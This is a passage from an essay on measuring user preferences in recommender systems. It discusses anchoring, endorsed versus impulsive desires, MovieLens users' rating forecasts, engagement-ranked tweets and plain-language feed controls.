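Although the level of the students' offers was arbitrary, more than 95 percent of them ranked the products sensibly, valuing the keyboard above the trackball and the better wine above the other.

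Ariely and colleagues suggest that people start with a range of acceptable prices. Someone might consider anything from $5 to $30 reasonable for an average wine. If they are asked whether they would pay $25 for it and say yes, for whatever reason, then to be consistent they must value a rare wine at more than $25. Their later answers follow from the first in the same way. A long record of consistent choices could therefore begin with an arbitrary answer.

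Each fifth contained only about 11 students, so the ratios in the table are imprecise. For the wines, the correlation between social security numbers and offers was 0.33, but with a sample of this size the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.07 to 0.55.

Ignorance about the products can't be the whole explanation, because anchors also affected people who knew exactly what they were pricing. In another experiment, 132 people heard an unpleasant 30-second tone. Some considered whether they would listen again for 10 cents, and others for 50 cents. Everyone then stated the lowest payment they would accept to hear the tone for various lengths of time. The averages were 40 cents after the low anchor, 60 cents after the high one and 44 cents with no anchor. *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value*, a follow-up paper, concludes that the same person might value an item at $10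 or at $30, depending on accidents such as which price they considered first.

If they are right, hiding a displayed rating doesn't uncover *u*, because some other influence takes its place. A recommender could still trust comparisons between similar items more than absolute scores. It would also have to be careful with a new user's first recommendations, which may help create the tastes it later measures.

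However, the first experiment was an easy test of whether the order of the offers would stay the same under anchoring. Each student used the same number for all six products, so the anchor couldn't favour one product over another. On a film site, every film has its own displayed rating, so anchoring could change the order too.

### Desires that people endorse

People can want something and wish they didn't. In *Recommended Selves*, Brown (2026) follows the philosopher Harry Frankfurt in separating first-order desires, which people simply have, from second-order desires, which they endorse on reflection. In Brown's example, a lawyer chose her career to please her parents. She truly wants to paint, but a system that learned only from her behaviour would recommend more law because she does that job every day.

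Brown argues that being authentic requires self-understanding as well as acting on the desires one endorses. This allows for preferences that people construct as they go along. The lawyer may form her wish to paint only when a colleague asks whether she had always seen herself in law. How well she forms it depends on how much she understands about what suits her. A recommendation can help her understand this, much as a friend's advice would, if she knows why the system made it. Without an explanation, she might draw the wrong conclusion about herself.

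Correcting for bias then means estimating what the user would endorse, even if they never click on it. Behaviour gives little information about this, so Brown wants recommenders that users can control and that explain their suggestions.

It is unclear how much someone must reflect before a preference counts as true. They might endorse watching more documentaries after a minute's thought, but decide after an hour that they only wanted to impress their friends.

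### The claim of the impulsive self

Reflective plans can also leave out real pleasures, such as the silly clips that make a tired commuter laugh but would never appear on that person's list of goals. Brown grants that children, who say what they think with little care for convention, may be authentic in a sense that the account leaves out. These omissions make it hard to justify giving the impulsive self no weight, as Kleinberg and colleagues do in their model of a feed.

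A compromise is to give reflective value a weight *w* and immediate appeal a weight 1 − *w*. Suppose a documentary scores 8 for reflective value and 2 for immediate appeal, while a quiz show scores 5 and 7. The totals are

documentary: 8*w* + 2(1 − *w*) = 2 + 6*w*

quiz show: 5*w* + 7(1 − *w*) = 7 − 2*w*

The documentary ranks higher only if *w* is above 0.625. Even perfect measurements of all four scores would not determine what *w* should be, because that depends on how much each self's wishes should count. Either the user or the platform has to make that judgement.

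Under this compromise, a correction should leave enjoyable impulses alone and remove effects that serve neither self, such as the extra clicks a poor film gets from being listed first.

Some recommendations are bad whichever of these views is right. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* proposes recommending an outing only if it is likely enough to be worth the trip. Suppose a restaurant across town has an expected benefit of 5, with a typical error of 2, and the burden of travel is 4 on the same scale. If the errors follow a bell curve, the chance that the trip is worthwhile is 69 percent. For a nearby café with an expected benefit of 4, the same error and a travel burden of 1, the chance is 93 percent. A system that required 80 percent would suggest only the café. This method still needs an estimate of the benefit, but the estimate can be rough. Its designers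 have tested it only in simulations.

### Asking people what they will like

A recommender could also ask users for their opinion before they choose. From March 2023 to May 2024, a row on the MovieLens home page asked members whether they had seen a particular film. Those who hadn't could say how many stars they expected to give it and how sure they were. Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues (2024) released the results in *The MovieLens Beliefs Dataset*. Members ignored 98.8 percent of the 3.0 million prompts, but still gave forecasts for 26,020 member-film pairs.

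Chen and colleagues could check 551 of these forecasts, made by 277 members who rated the film at least a day later, typically after about two months. They compared the forecasts with MovieLens's own predictions and with those of recommenders they trained on up to 33 million ratings. One used matrix factorisation, and another predicted each rating from the member's ratings of similar films. A third, the combined model, used all the machine predictions along with facts about the film and the member.

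| Source of the forecast | Correlation with the later rating | Average error (stars) | Pairs of films in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| The member | 0.69 | 0.61 | 72% |
| Combined model | 0.59 | 0.72 | 66% |
| Similar films | 0.56 | 0.73 | 67% |
| Matrix factorisation | 0.54 | 0.73 | 64% |
| MovieLens | 0.34 | 0.84 | 56% |
| The film's average rating | 0.25 | 0.86 | 62% |

Members also had information that the machine predictions did not capture. Adding the member's forecast to the combined model cut its squared error by 26 percent, but adding all the machine information to the member's forecast brought no detectable improvement.

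The benefit for ranking is less certain. The last column covers only the 77 members who gave different ratings to at least two films, and the trained models were statistically indistinguishable from the members. Adding the forecast to the combined model raised the share of correctly ordered pairs from 66 to 71 percent, but the true change could be anywhere from a loss of 3 percentage points to a gain of 13. A platform that only needs to rank films may gain much less than the 26 percent figure suggests.

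The system would also have to keep asking members for forecasts. Chen and colleagues tried replacing a member's current forecast with summaries of their earlier ones, weighted towards similar films. The summaries made no detectable difference, while the current forecast still helped a great deal. Members' stated confidence added little, and the surest members were, if anything, too optimistic.

### Which forecasts could be checked

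People mostly watch what they expect to enjoy. Members later rated 10.2 percent of the films they had expected to give five stars, but only 0.6 percent of those they had expected to give one. To adjust for this, Chen and colleagues used inverse propensity scoring, based on the estimated probability that a member would rate a film after making a given forecast. With this adjustment, the correlation between members' forecasts and their later ratings was 0.75 for films with at least 195 earlier ratings, compared with 0.53 for matrix factorisation and 0.44 for MovieLens.

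This weighting assumes that members with the same recorded characteristics are equally likely to rate a film whether they loved or hated it, but they may well be more likely to rate films they loved. Weighting also cannot represent members who never answer. Only 3,200 of the 22,382 members who saw a prompt gave a forecast. These members are probably unusually keen even for a site for film enthusiasts, and casual viewers might predict their own ratings less well.

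The comparison also put MovieLens's recommender at a disadvantage. For 445 of the 551 forecasts, the film was among the hundred that MovieLens had ranked highest for that member, so its predictions were all similar. Their correlation with later ratings was 0.21 for these films and 0.54 for 60 films from a broader sample. For members' own forecasts, the correlations were 0.64 and 0.84. MovieLens could separate good films from bad ones reasonably well, but it was poor at ordering the films it ranked highest, which a page of recommendations requires.

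In another 238 cases, members said they had not seen a film that they had rated, typically about four years earlier. Their forecasts correlated at 0.67 with those old ratings. This is some evidence that tastes are stable, because people who had forgotten a film were unlikely to be repeating a remembered score. But a film's reputation could explain much of the agreement, and the machines did at least as well on these older, widely rated films, with correlations from 0.69 to 0.73.

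### How recommendations change expectations

If recommendations shape what people expect to like, the forecasts they give a platform may repeat its own predictions. Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022), in *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, tested this in an earlier experiment with 1,006 MovieLens members. They took the 750 films that the site predicted each member would like most and divided them at random into three groups. The site could recommend films from the first group and asked members about some of them. It asked about films from the second group but never recommended them, and it neither recommended nor asked about films from the third.

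Over six months, members watched 1.2 percent of the films in the group that the site left alone, 1.4 percent of those it only asked about and 3.2 percent of those it could recommend. The figures are based on a strict measure of viewing and cover films that the site used and closely matched films from the other groups. Drawing attention to a film by asking about it therefore increased viewing much less than recommending it did.

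On average, however, recommendations did not bring members' expectations detectably closer to the site's predictions. They did so only when members had been unsure, and the estimated shift was just 0.06 stars even for the least certain members. The true effect may be larger, because members who watched the film no longer gave a forecast and so dropped out of the comparison. Recommendations also made members more likely to open a film's details page, which moved their expectations further.

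*The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* (Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the work, concludes that the information in recommendations matters more than the exposure they provide, particularly for less experienced consumers. These consumers may have the most to learn from a recommendation, but their forecasts then also depend on it the most.

As with anchored ratings, following the site's prediction can be sensible, but the platform shouldn't treat a user's new forecast as independent evidence. It can reduce the problem by asking users for forecasts before recommending anything. The survey in this experiment showed only a title and a poster, without the site's prediction.

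Members seem to have rarely copied MovieLens's predictions in the data that Chen and colleagues used. Members' forecasts matched the prediction, rounded to the nearest half star, 14.9 percent of the time. Pairing each member's forecasts at random with the predictions for their other films produced a match 13.1 percent of the time.

### Ranking tweets by what users say they want

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared the tweets that rank highly for engagement with those users say they want. In February 2023, they recruited 806 Twitter users. For each person, they collected the first ten tweets in Twitter's engagement-based ranking and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw these tweets in random order and said, for each one, whether they wanted to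 see more like it.

Users wanted the tweets from the engagement ranking only slightly more than those from the chronological ranking, by 0.06 standard deviations. When the tweets were political, users wanted the engagement ranking's selection less, by 0.18. The engagement ranking also selected tweets that expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies (by 0.24). Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the engagement ranking.

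Milli and colleagues then simulated a ranking based on the answers. They gave each tweet 1 point for a yes, 0 for indifference and −1 for a no, and kept each user's top ten out of about twenty. This list was less angry and less partisan than the engagement ranking, but almost all the fall in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side. It also contained fewer attacks on the user's own side, but about as many on the other side.

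Agan and colleagues found the opposite pattern for race and religion on Facebook, where users' stated wishes favoured their own group less than the ranking did. Some political favouritism may therefore be a preference that people endorse. A platform that followed Brown's account would have a reason to respect that preference, even if showing people more of their opponents' views would be better for public debate.

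The simulated list drew on a small pool of tweets, half of them from the engagement ranking. That pool may have held too few civil tweets from the other side for users to pick. Many tweets also had tied scores, which left some room to improve the list without overriding anyone's answers. When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility towards the other side, hostile content fell sharply and users did not see more from their own side.

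### Reflection inside the feed

Users rarely state their preferences on a settings page, and those who do often forget to update them. Buttons such as "not interested" are easier to reach, but people can't easily tell what effect the buttons have. *Compass* (Barua, Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes a browser extension that instead asks users about their preferences while they watch YouTube Shorts.

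A user might tell Compass to show more scientific fun facts. When a video about human culture comes up, Compass asks whether it counts as one, and widens its description of the preference if the user says yes. If someone watches several video game clips and then dislikes one, Compass may suggest avoiding video games. Compass inserts and removes videos to match the user's preferences. Because YouTube learns from behaviour, Compass also simulates viewing and other engagement that fits the stated preferences.

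In a ten-day study, Barua and colleagues compared Compass with a version that left users to write their preferences and start the adjustments themselves. Compass users revised their preferences 11.5 times on average, compared with 0.14 times for users of the other version. Videos that users wanted to see made up 49.3 percent of feeds with Compass and 20.3 percent with the other version. Usability scores were almost equal, at 84.1 and 83.2, which suggests that the questions did not make casual browsing much harder.

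The study had only 15 participants. Barua and colleagues attribute much of the better match to Compass's automatic simulation of engagement, so the study can't separate the benefit of reflecting on one's preferences from the benefit of having software act on them. Compass also suggests preferences based on what people already watch, so part of the match may come from users adjusting their stated preferences to fit their feeds.

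### Instructions in plain language

Large platforms have begun to accept requests in users' own words. *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?* (Trattner, 2026) reports that Meta announced such controls for Facebook on 13 October 2026. Users can describe their interests or comment on what they see, a language model interprets the text, and recommendations can change within the same session. Meta says it combines these instructions with its existing signals.

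Suppose a system scores items by predicted engagement, giving a disaster video 5 and a local news story 3.5. The user asks for fewer disaster videos, so the system subtracts 2 points from each of them, which puts the news story ahead. The user then watches two disaster videos during a flood, and the score of the next one rises to 6. The system still subtracts 2 points, but that leaves 4, so the user's later behaviour has outweighed the request and disaster videos rank first again.

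Trattner would treat requests differently depending on what the user meant. "Show less" can remain one signal among many. But if a user pauses a topic for a month, the pause should last a month, even if the user reads a related article during it. The user should also be able to suspend one topic without losing accounts they chose to follow.

A binding pause lets users put their considered choices ahead of their impulses for a limited time, and they decide when. It may be too rigid for someone whose interests change quickly. Meta's Threads deals with this by making users' requests to change their feeds temporary. PPC Land's *Meta lets Threads users boss the algorithm around for three days* reports that requests expire after three days and that users can repost someone else's request to apply it to their own feed. The three-day limit suits a sports fan during a tournament better than someone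 who wants to stop seeing diet advice for good.

### Answers have biases of their own

The wording and format of a question can change the answer. Ariely and colleagues cite a study in which people judged two political candidates, one who would bring 1,000 jobs to the district and one who would bring 5,000 but had a drink-driving conviction. People who judged the candidates separately favoured the first, while people who compared them side by side preferred the second. Similarly, asking users to give each film a star rating could produce a different ranking from asking which of two films they would rather see.

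Self-image is a harder problem. People may say they want more science and less gossip because they would like to be that sort of person. The Facebook audits of racial and religious favouritism raised a similar concern, since users might not be candid with an interviewer. A good match between users' forecasts and their ratings does not rule this out, because self-image can affect both. Someone who thinks of themselves as a lover of serious cinema might expect to give a slow classic five stars and then do so despite being bored for three hours.

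Psychologists also have evidence that people are poor at predicting their own feelings. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment in which people predicted their enjoyment of an event better from a stranger's reaction than from a description of the event. If that held for films, the average rating from other members should predict a member's later rating better than the member's own forecast. On MovieLens, the averages had a correlation of 0.25 with later ratings, while the forecasts had a correlation of 0.69. The forecasts were also accurate on average to within 0.02 stars. Poor forecasting is therefore a weak objection to asking film enthusiasts what they will like. It may be a stronger objection when people have little experience with what they are predicting, such as a move to a new city.

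### When answers and clicks can check each other

Users' answers and behaviour are both imperfect measures of preference, and they are most useful together when their errors have different causes. Suppose true preference has a variance of 1, and each measure adds an error with a variance of 1. If the errors are unrelated, the correlation between answers and behaviour is 0.5. If half of each error's variance comes from a shared source, such as a displayed rating that influences both, the correlation rises to 0.75, even though neither measure has become more accurate.

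A platform therefore learns more by changing one source of error at a time. For example, it could randomly assign each user one of two wordings of a question about documentaries. If one wording made far more people say they wanted documentaries, but both groups then watched equally many, the extra enthusiasm probably came from the wording.

A platform can use users' forecasts to check clicks in a similar way. Suppose users expect to enjoy a set of films equally, but 30 percent click the film at rank 1 and 12 percent click the one at rank 5. Position is then a likely cause of the difference. Randomly swapping the films' positions is still a better test where a platform can do it, because the ranking may reflect something the forecasts don't capture.

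Comparing a forecast, a choice and a later rating can also narrow down what went wrong:

| Forecast | What the user did | Later rating | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 stars | Watched it | 2 stars | A misleading title, or a poor forecast |
| 2 stars | Watched it | 2 stars | Impulse, or a friend's choice of film |
| 2 stars | Watched it | 4.5 stars | A pleasant surprise, or a rating anchored by a high average |
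| 4.5 stars | Passed it over every evening | None | An aspiration, or a film saved for the right occasion |

A follow-up question could often decide between the explanations in a row. A platform doesn't need answers from everybody to learn what a pattern usually means. MovieLens collected about 37,000 responses even though 98.8 percent of prompts went unanswered. The bigger problem is that people who answer may differ from people who don't in ways that also affect how they click. A platform could pay a random sample of users to answer a few questions, which would bring in some of the people who normally ignore them. It could then check whether the same patterns mean the same thing for both groups.
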